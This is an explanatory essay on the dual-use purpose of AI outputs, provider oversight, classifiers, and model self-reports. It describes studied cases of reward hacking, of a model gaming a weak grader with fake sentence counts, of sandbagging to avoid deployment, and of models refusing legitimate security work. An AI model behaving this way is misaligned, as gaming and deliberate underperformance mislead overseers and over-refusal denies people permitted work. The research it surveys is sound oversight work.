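# Knowing what a generative AI model's outputs are for, and who answers for them

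## What it means to know what a model's output is doing

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, code, images or other content on request. The provider is the company that trains the model and serves it to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product or for a task, and is sometimes the provider itself. The user is whoever sends the requests, whether a person or another program. Many models now also work as agents, acting through tools such as a browser, a code runner or an e-mail account over many steps, often with nobody watching each one.

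Providers can usually read what their models produce, but they mostly cannot see how it is used. A paragraph goes into an email, or a script runs on a server unknown to the provider, and whether that use is legitimate or criminal depends on facts that were not in the request. People who work on AI safety and governance disagree about how to close this gap, and about who should answer for the harm when it remains open. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions about an output: what it does, what it is for, and who is behind it.

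### One script, three requesters

Suppose a company runs its own e-mail server on Microsoft Exchange, and someone asks a model for a script that copies every mailbox on it. The answer will be short, because Exchange has a built-in command for the job. According to Microsoft's *New-MailboxExportRequest*, the command's manual, an operator names a mailbox and a file in a shared network folder, and the server starts copying the contents of the one into the other. To cover the whole company, the script lists all the mailboxes and repeats the command for each:

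```
Get-Mailbox -ResultSize Unlimited | ForEach-Object {
  New-MailboxExportRequest -Mailbox $_.Alias -FilePath "\\SERVER01\PSTFileShare\$($_.Alias).pst"
}
```

An administrator might export a mailbox as a backup, and an auditor might do so because a lawsuit obliges the company to hand over its correspondence. Microsoft's *Mailbox import and export requests* lists mailbox snapshots and legal discovery as ordinary reasons to export mail. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Its entry *Email Collection* (2020) records that the Russian espionage group APT29 used this same command to steal the mail of executives and IT staff in the SolarWinds compromise, a spying campaign discovered in December 2020. The group then ran a second command to check the progress of the exports, as a careful administrator would.

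The code can be identical in all three cases, down to the file path. A thief could conveniently gather the files in the shared folder and then take them in a separate step that isn't in the script.

Security companies face the same problem when they detect such a script. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, has a detection rule called *Exchange Mailbox Export via PowerShell* that raises an alert when a script contains the command along with a mailbox and a file path. All three requesters' scripts would trigger it. Elastic rates the alert as medium severity. In its guide, which it drafted with generative AI and then reviewed, Elastic tells analysts to find out who started the export, from which machine, and whether it matches an approved request or a support ticket. Almost none of that information is in the script, and the clues that are there can mislead. The guide treats an export of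 many mailboxes as riskier, but APT29 chose particular people, while an administrator making a backup exports every mailbox.

Anyone who knows Exchange can work out what the script does by reading it, but not what it is for. Who is behind it is a separate question. By default, Exchange gives no group of staff the role needed to run the command, so the company has to grant it deliberately. This is a real check on identity, but an intruder with an administrator's password passes it, and so does a genuine administrator who has decided to sell the mail. Investigators may also be certain that an export was a theft without knowing who committed it.

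People usually call an output that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends *dual use*, and such outputs aren't limited to code. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing e-mails, which trick their readers into opening something harmful. The text may be an ordinary note about a deadline, with a link to click. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to when it writes the note, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing e-mails would have to refuse to write any e-mails. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. They originally included intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that the model has no information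 about who has consented.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to the blanket claim, arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. This seems right, but it doesn't refute the narrower point about purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is worthwhile for a provider to make its model refuse all nudes, even though some of those refusals will be wrong, but the provider still won't know what any particular image was for.

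### What a model could know about its own output

Knowing what its output is doing could mean three things for a model. It could accurately describe its action, for example that a script starts one export per mailbox and writes the copies to a shared folder. It could forecast the consequences, such as that the copying may take several hours, as Microsoft warns, and that anyone with access to the folder will then be able to read the chief executive's mail. Or it could know what purpose the script will serve. A capable model can manage the description and a fair part of the forecast, since both follow from how Exchange works. To determine the purpose, it has only what the user typed and whatever else the deployer has provided. If the user typed "for the auditors", the model has only the user's claim, which the thief could have typed just as easily.

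None of this settles whether the model has a purpose of its own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals on this point. An observer can be fairly sure that a dog wants unattended food, and can work out from its behaviour what it believes. With a language model, the observer is unsure of both the wants and the beliefs, and cannot work out both from behaviour alone. In plain conversation, a model's acts are also hard to tell apart from its statements, so the observer has no separate conduct to check the statements against. Agents are easier in this one respect, because if an agent runs the mailbox script, there will be files in the folder whatever the model writes about them.

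The classic account of this kind of knowledge in people comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), she held that whoever does something intentionally knows that they are doing it. In her best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also retells in its survey of theories of action, a man moves his arms up and down to work a pump that sends poisoned water into a house, because he wants the people inside dead. Moving his arms, working the pump and pumping the water are one action under different descriptions, and it is intentional only under the descriptions he would recognise. If he honestly had no idea he was pumping water, he wasn't doing that intentionally. He knows what he is doing "without observation", so he doesn't have to watch his arms to find out. The Routledge Encyclopedia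 of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) gives her comparison between a shopper with a shopping list and a detective who follows him and lists what he buys. If list and basket disagree, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper corrects the basket. Philosophers still argue about how far the account holds. Donald Davidson's counterexample was a writer pressing hard to make ten carbon copies, who makes them intentionally if it works, without knowing that it is working. But the comparison applies well enough to a model's output. The person who asks for the mailbox script knows what it is for in the way the shopper knows what he is buying. The provider is in the detective's position, and the model that wrote the script is too, as far as the user's purpose goes.

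An outsider can't use the shopper's kind of knowledge directly, but can check a claim if it is definite enough to be wrong and there is a record that the claimant didn't write. Checking a description is easy, because the outsider can run the script on a test server and look at the files. Checking a forecast takes a little more discipline, because someone has to write it down before the run. A mismatch still needs interpreting. If an agent reports that it copied 400 mailboxes and the folder holds 380 files, either the report is false or the copying failed partway, and the count alone doesn't show which.

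Purpose is much harder to check, because the record has to come from outside the exchange between user and model. It might be an audit letter that predates the request, a ticket in the company's system, or a record of where the files went later. At best, these show that the stated purpose fits the facts. They can't rule out a second purpose, since an auditor with a genuine letter can still keep a private copy of the files.

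### What a provider can see

The provider holds only part of that record. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe what it holds in the usual arrangement, where the model runs on the provider's computers and everything else runs on the deployer's. For each call to the model, the provider has the input, output, time, session identifier and account, and they assume that it keeps these in a log for a limited period. It does not see the tools, the software around the model, any rewriting of the input before it arrives, or what the agent does in the world.

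The line is a little less clear than that, because an agent's tool calls are also output. The provider can see the model's request to run the mailbox script and any result the deployer's software sends back. It cannot confirm that the script ran, where it ran, or that the result is genuine. The company that owns the mail server can see the export, the staff account and any large transfer out of the building that night, but not which model session, if any, was involved. Chocron and colleagues use the term *agent attribution* for connecting these two sets of evidence.

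The provider can, however, look at many requests together. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Either would be an ordinary question from an IT department. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think an account is far easier to judge after the fact than a single request is as it comes in, because the account may have made hundreds of requests and by then there may have been an actual attack to compare them with.

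This only works if somebody keeps the requests. By default, OpenAI stores prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days (longer in some cases), along with the labels assigned by its classifiers, smaller programs or models that mark content as allowed or suspect. Customers who get OpenAI's approval can instead have *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not keep the content of requests and answers after processing them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers check each interaction separately, and that some serious risks may only become visible across several. Such systems would treat Houze's two conversations as unrelated questions.

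In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a remedy called Private Safety Processing, which is meant to catch patterns across interactions without showing staff the content. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI receives a narrow signal identifying the type of activity and uses it to decide whether to act. Customers investigate the alert in their own systems and can choose to hand over material. Relying on the customer to investigate is reasonable when the customer is a company with one crooked employee, but much less so when the customer is the thief.

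Anthropic took the opposite approach that same month, announcing that it would require 30 days' data retention on its most capable models. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that by early September business customers had objected and the company was backing away from the requirement, with a new safeguards system that should eventually give them the privacy of zero retention. This suggests that commercial pressure pushes providers towards keeping less data.

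With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the provider can lose all view of how the model is used. If the thief runs the model on a private machine, no call reaches any company, so there is no account and no provider's log. The provider loses its view because the thief runs the model privately, rather than because the weights are open. Chocron and colleagues note that hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI also serve open models, and calls to those services pass through a company and belong to an account.

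### Who answers, and to whom

Once the mail has been sent, accountability requires more than everybody knowing how it was sent, at least as political scientists use the word. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which concerns the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences need not follow every time, but if they are impossible, the actor is merely supplying information. Transparency alone is not enough either, because publishing something does not mean that any particular body will scrutinise it. A provider's report on how people misuse its models may be very informative and still not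 amount to accountability, if nobody is in a position to question it and act on the answers.

Bovens's definition leaves open who should answer. Helen Nissenbaum took up that question in 1996. In her account, people are to blame for a harm when they caused it through faulty action, and they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She worried that in a society full of computers nobody would step forward, because too many people contribute to any system, developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, everyone can blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) combines the two accounts and concludes that any scheme of accountability must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

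The thief is the obvious one to answer for the stolen mail, if anyone can find them. Other candidates are the company that let a password leak, the deployer whose assistant wrote the script for an account it had never checked, and the provider that served the model. They would answer for different things, and perhaps to different forums, such as the employees whose letters were exposed, a privacy regulator or a criminal court. The consequences could range from a closed account to damages or prison. The model itself doesn't belong on the list. It can produce an explanation on request, but it has no money or job to lose, and holding it responsible would be blaming the computer, which is what worried Nissenbaum.

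What the provider knew also matters. In a variant of the pump case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man takes a job pumping water, finds out that it is poisonous, and carries on. On this view, he poisons the household intentionally, even though he never wanted to hurt anyone. A provider that learns what an account is doing and continues to serve it seems to be in much the same position. The case of a provider that has arranged not to find out is less clear. Cooper and colleagues allow that a party may have to answer for harm it did not directly cause because it has the means to pay or can explain what happened. This is one way to deal with a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody meets the ordinary conditions of blame.

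There are five main views on how to close the distance between what a model produces and what people do with it:

1. Providers can judge requests and answers by their content, and block the harmful ones.
2. Developers can make the model itself report what it is doing, truthfully enough for other people to rely on.
3. Providers must know who their users are, and keep the most sensitive abilities for people whose identity and work they have checked.
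4. Every action an agent takes must lead back to an account, so that whoever suffers the harm can find the organisation behind it.
5. Organisations should answer for the harm their models do whatever they knew about it, which gives them a reason to find out.

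## The view that requests and answers can be judged by their content

A provider that judges requests and answers by their content doesn't have to find out who its users are. If a request or an answer looks dangerous enough, the provider blocks it before the user gets the dangerous part, whereas a ban or a lawsuit comes after the harm is done. Blocking works even on the first message from a new account under a false name. It also works at scale, since a program can check every message and a staff of human reviewers could not.

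The laboratories also argue that content safeguards let them release strong models to the public at all. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so when it released the model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company built a more precise filter. The crude filter allowed people to use the model in June for unrelated tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet.

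On this view, a provider can usually manage without knowing a person's purpose, because most answers are harmless whoever receives them and some are too dangerous to give to anyone. The approach is harder to apply to answers that fall between these two groups.

### Classifiers and the weaker model

*Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the time of GPT-4, already described such filters on both requests and answers, which developers trained on examples labelled harmful or benign. Fable 5's classifiers are a more elaborate version. For biology, Anthropic writes rules that define which topics are in scope, produces training examples from the rules, and trains a smaller model on those examples. When the classifier makes too many mistakes, staff rewrite the rules and train it again.

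The classifiers run on every request. Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, explains that they also check everything else the model reads, such as files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger one with text that somebody else wrote. They can stop an answer partway through. When a classifier is triggered, Anthropic's apps usually send the request to a weaker model and label the answer with that model's name. At present, Opus 5 answers the flagged biology questions and Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive hacking. Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning get no answer.

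Routing flagged requests to Opus 5 reduces the harm from mistakes, and the provider doesn't have to work out who is asking. If a nurse's question about a toxin triggers the classifier, the nurse still gets a decent answer. A weapons developer who triggers it also gets Opus 5, which lacks the extra ability that made Fable 5 dangerous.

It does have to decide where to draw the line. For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes:

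- *Prohibited uses*, such as writing ransomware or moving stolen data off its owner's machines, help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic intends to block them all.
- *High-risk dual use* covers what professional testers do when a company pays them to break in, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
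- *Low-risk dual use*, such as scanning public systems, often gets through, though the classifiers still block a large fraction.
- *Benign uses* include debugging, log analysis and general IT administration, which Anthropic doesn't intend to block.

The mailbox script would presumably count as IT administration, reasonably, since most people who ask for it are administrators. Sending the finished files to an outside server would be prohibited if the mail was stolen, but the thief can do that step by hand. For the high-risk class, Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but the text doesn't reliably show either.

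Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a *safety margin*, which means the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also reduces the harm from some jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards, because a user who gets only slightly past the classifiers' threshold usually reaches harmless content.

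The margin also inconveniences ordinary programmers, as an episode in June showed. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but admits that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic also found in its own tests that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, programmers are being interrupted more often in return for very little protection.

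### Grading the answer instead of the asker

A classifier gives a yes or a no, but OpenAI has tried to train the model itself to adjust how much it says. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in the older method, which taught a model to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to want. In the paper's example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 received two requests for the same technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

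OpenAI's alternative, *safe completion*, is to judge how much harm the answer could enable. In the first of two training stages, a reasoning model is given a request and the company's written policy for that kind of content, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model removes the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining answers from the request alone. It learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests something safer.

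In the second stage, automatic graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety, *s*, and for helpfulness, *h*. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

With made-up numbers, complete instructions for a bomb might score *h* = 1 for helpfulness and *s* = 0 for safety, and earn a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and earn 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous quantities could score *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, and earn 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. The user's intent still matters, though. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the policy requires the model to refuse even information it would give to other people.

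OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic. The team first compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4. In a second comparison, between two released models, GPT-5 scored higher than o3 on safety by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. These larger gains overstate the method's effect, because GPT-5 also differs from o3 in many other ways.

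The biology results show the same pattern. On 620 requests where a detailed answer could be dangerous, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the two versions were equally safe, and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

Most of these grades came from an AI model. Human reviewers, who judged answers to 2,000 requests without seeing OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with its grades. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. The clearest benefit is therefore more help for users at about the same level of safety. "Safe" here means that a grader thought the answer unlikely to enable harm, since nobody checked what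 users did next. The approach also denies some honest users the information they ask for. A licensed fireworks operator who asks GPT-5 about the firing circuit gets no figures, only a pointer to the standards and an offer to draft a checklist for the supplier.

### Answering everyone who might have asked

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives a rule of thumb for the same middle ground. Claude should imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. The example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are curious or careful, the information is easy to find, and a poisoner gains little from it, so Claude should probably answer. A request for detailed instructions for making such gases at home deserves more hesitation.

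Anthropic gives no formula, but the reasoning comes down to a comparison. Suppose a fraction *q* of the senders mean harm. An answer brings each honest sender a benefit *b* and lets each malicious sender do extra damage *d*. Then Claude should answer when

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,d$$

If one sender in a million is malicious, refusing makes sense only when the damage that sender could do is about a million times the benefit to each of the others. The damage from a weapon that could kill thousands is plausibly that large, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse requests that could help someone build one, even if the person asking is probably doing vaccine research. When the possible damage is slight, Claude can answer even if most senders are malicious.

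I think this is roughly how a provider should act when it can't know the purpose.

The weak point is *q*, because Claude has to guess it from the wording of the request, and a thief who knows this will write like an administrator. Anthropic accepts that Claude will get some of these cases wrong. It says Claude need not act as the last line of defence, and that a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the harm. That may be fair, but it does little for the people whose mail was stolen unless somebody can find the user who lied.

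### Reading an account's whole history

Requests for the parts of a tool can each look innocent, like the two conversations in Houze's example. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide from the security company Irregular, gives the example of a port scanner, a program that finds which services a machine exposes. A user can get one by asking first for a script that runs through a list and then for code that connects to a given port. Irregular suggests that providers consider the user's history, which can distinguish a newcomer who immediately asks for advanced exploits from someone with a long record of defensive research.

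*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined the activity of 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, and the study includes only those with enough detail to analyse. The team summarised each account's activity and matched it to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations. They scored each account from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact.

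They had a good reason to add rather than multiply. Multiplying would give an account with no sign of bad intent a score of zero, however dangerous its output, so the provider would miss an inexperienced user who stumbled into making a self-spreading exploit. Adding lets the provider notice such an account without deciding what its owner wanted.

Most of the users were preparing attacks. Of the 832, 560 worked on malware, and nearly two-thirds sought help with disguising files or code. Only 54 used Claude for *lateral movement*, or going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Their average score was 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as good a marker of high risk. Stealing stored passwords and using remote connections were also three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the group overall.

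Technical skill and the number of techniques used correlated only weakly with risk (below 0.3). One spying operation, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. It stood out because the attackers had built software around Claude that let it carry out many stages of an attack on its own.

These signals separate the worst banned accounts from the rest. The study has no comparison group of innocent users, so it can't show how many paid security testers, who also move laterally through networks, would trigger the same signals. The scoring also appears to weight lateral movement heavily, which may produce part of the result. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain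 some of the rise.

Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to look for the techniques that go with high scores. But judging whole histories loses part of the original appeal of content safeguards, because some of the harm may already have happened by the time a pattern is visible.

### Why most flags are wrong

All of these methods have to find a few harmful conversations among a great many harmless ones. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. That gives 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the share of flags that are right is

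$$\frac{95}{95 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

More than 99 in 100 flags are for harmless conversations. Catching every harmful conversation would raise the share of correct flags to only about 1%. To make half the flags correct, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 100,000.

Whether this matters depends on what the provider does with flagged conversations. Sending them to a weaker model seems worthwhile, since one harmless conversation in a thousand gets a somewhat worse answer and 95 of the 100 harmful ones are kept from the strong model. If the provider closes the account or calls the police instead, the same classifier would do serious harm. Irregular lists some gentler options, such as answering while monitoring the account.

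A second check can help a great deal. Say it looks only at the flagged conversations, and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. Then 85.5 true alarms and 100 false ones remain on average:

$$\frac{85.5}{85.5 + 100} \approx 46\%$$

A small team of investigators could read 185 conversations. But the two checks together miss 14 or 15 of the 100 harmful conversations, while the classifier alone misses five.

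But the 46% figure holds only if the checks make their mistakes independently, and they probably don't. The 10,000 false alarms are the harmless conversations that look most like attacks, such as a student taking a piece of malware apart, so a second model reading the same words will tend to make the same mistake. If the second model also flags half of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 5,000 remain, and the share of correct flags falls below 2%.

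*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this clustering. The researchers collected 2,390 legitimate cybersecurity requests and compared each with the ten others closest to it in meaning. When a model had refused a request, 32.7% of these neighbours had also been refused, compared with 12.3% when it had not. The study covered refusals by models, not pairs of classifiers, but two safeguards trained on similar examples of harm would probably make mistakes on similar requests. A second check is therefore more useful if it draws on something other than the text, such as a support ticket.

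### Legitimate work that gets blocked

Campbell and colleagues also measured how these mistakes affect honest users. Their requests came from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests or gave only vague help. The rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack and 34.3% for analysing malware. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded those requests to remove the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks.

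These models are old now, and the researchers detected refusals by matching stock phrases, so the exact rates shouldn't carry much weight. But the problem persists. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, was investigating an attack on its systems driven by OpenAI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its analysts had to submit real attack commands to commercial models, whose safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" and blocked them. Fortune (2026) reported that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among benign uses, so these blocks were errors by its own standard.

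Other professionals have had the same problem. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* gives that name to the friction security teams face, and advises them to track how often models refuse their work. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Campbell and colleagues add that the burden falls on defenders instead of attackers, who can choose a model without safeguards. The laboratories can reply that such attackers still lack the extra capabilities of the strongest models, which are what the safeguards protect.

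Anthropic doesn't deny that it blocks too much. It has cited users' complaints about overly broad safeguards as a sign that the safeguards are strong, and on its help page it still warns people doing routine security work to expect high fallback rates. A better reply is that a provider can start with a broad filter and narrow it. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on rules that described benign uses in detail, and found in testing that biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users can now get Fable 5's help with lab results and symptoms. However, the 85% figure measures only the drop in blocking. Anthropic gave no matching figure for harmful requests that get through, saying only that the new version still generally flags harmful requests.

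Better rules help when harmless and dangerous questions are worded differently, as with a question about a blood test and one about growing a virus. They can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons developer who sends the same question, and Anthropic still routes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. To block fewer legitimate requests on Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic is now also considering signals of how trustworthy an account is, and security professionals can apply for verified access.

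## The view that the model can be made to report what it is doing

Classifiers judge a request or an answer from the outside, but a developer can also question the model that did the work. Suppose a company asks an agent to export the mailboxes of twenty employees overnight for a lawsuit. In the morning, somebody has to establish what the agent did. A reviewer could read every command and result, but the record may be very long. In one security test that Anthropic investigated in 2026, a Claude model took almost 1,900 actions. The agent has already processed the whole task, so it can summarise it in seconds, and it can explain an unfamiliar script faster than most reviewers could work it out. This advantage shrinks on very long tasks, because the software around the model periodically replaces older material with a summary.

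The model may also have information that no reviewer has. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model answering questions about its own work can still draw on its activations from that work. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text, and they can hold reasoning that the model never wrote down. Researchers can also measure these activations and check parts of the model's report against them, which is hardly possible with a human witness.

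Supporters of this view want to get a report from the model with little effort, then check it before relying on it for anything important. They have five main methods.

### Reading, asking, rerunning and measuring

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People rarely read all of it. Usually a second model, the monitor, reads it and flags anything suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that misbehaving models often state their plans openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A developer can then see the plan and a stated reason for it in time to block the act. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by OpenAI's researchers, found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the actions. To check whether the written reasoning affects the answer, a researcher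 can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the reasoning may play little part in producing the answer.

A developer can also ask the model follow-up questions. Anthropic's investigators cut off a transcript, add a human message, such as a question about whether the target is real, and have the model answer as if interrupted. This sometimes reveals information the model did not write down while working. But the answers depend on the wording. "What's going on?" often got a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" So the investigators have to ask in several ways and at several points, and compare the answers with each other and with the record.

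The third method is to change one fact and rerun the model. Suppose the agent exported all 400 mailboxes instead of twenty, and the investigators suspect that the list of names failed to load. They can put the list back into the transcript and run the agent fifty times from that point. If it now exports twenty mailboxes in nearly every run, the missing list probably explains the mistake, whatever reasons the agent gives. This is the best of the five methods for finding causes because it doesn't rely on a self-report. However, an edited transcript may not match real conditions, and the model may carry on with something it had begun before the edit.

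Researchers can also read the activations directly. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the activations. Anthropic used two other tools. A *natural language autoencoder* turns an activation into a paragraph of description, and a *template lens* scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The autoencoder's descriptions can contain made-up details and the lens scores only single words, so Anthropic puts more weight on a finding when both tools point to the same concept.

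Anthropic still trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because its researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is slightly odd, since only those two methods depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly.

### Training a model to confess

The fifth method changes the model itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output after its answer. A system message asks for this *confession*, in which the model lists the instructions and constraints the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. The score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it earned by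 cheating and earns more by admitting it.

Barak and colleagues argue that a model which has learned to fool one grader need not fool the other, because telling the truth is usually easier. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, training will favour the trick. In its confession, the model could deny the trick, which might also work half the time. But it could instead show the grader exactly how the trick works, which is easy to do and verify. If the grader accepts an honest confession with probability *v* and a false denial with probability *t*, honesty earns more reward on average whenever *v* > *t*.

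OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak grader. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the grader became less accurate about the letters. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but those became more accurate, until the model was reporting nearly all of its failures.

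Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all answers, not just of those that broke instructions. If, for example, the model had broken its instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess 22% of those violations. OpenAI found that most of the missed confessions happened because the model was confused and had not recognised its mistake. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

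An admission is easy to check because it points to a particular command or sentence, but a report that nothing went wrong is much harder to check because the reviewer has to go through the whole task. Confessions also have a fixed form, and Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer its questions honestly and reveal nothing about a problem that nobody thought to ask about, whereas the problem might come up in passing in a chain of thought.

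The follow-up tests showed one apparent step backwards. In that test, the model had read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. After confession training, it often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to avoid that score.

Researchers got a similar result when they tried to make models report habits picked up in training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of an open-weight model and gave each a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the *adapter*, which made each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. They tested it on 56 models from a public test set, each of which had a hidden behaviour and had been trained to deny it. Given ten guesses per model, an automated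 investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their own behaviour at least once.

The researchers also tried the adapter on a model trained to exploit an automated grader's biases in 52 ways. The model reported 16 of them, up from two without the adapter, but never mentioned their shared aim of pleasing the grader. With the adapter, two models that were hiding their abilities reported this in 33% of responses, but models with other hidden behaviours also falsely reported it in 15.8% of theirs. A developer could use the adapter to get leads, but would then have to test for each behaviour directly.

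### Planting a concept and asking about it

These methods would be more convincing if models could observe their own internal states. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) gave early evidence that they can. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from the same information. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it had information about itself that its observable behaviour didn't reveal.

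There are other explanations. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the models needed special training to show the effect, and that a model may predict itself better than another model can because the two learned from different data. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that Binder and colleagues had themselves noted that the model might be simulating its own answer and then describing the result. That would be useful for forecasting, but it would not require the model to inspect anything.

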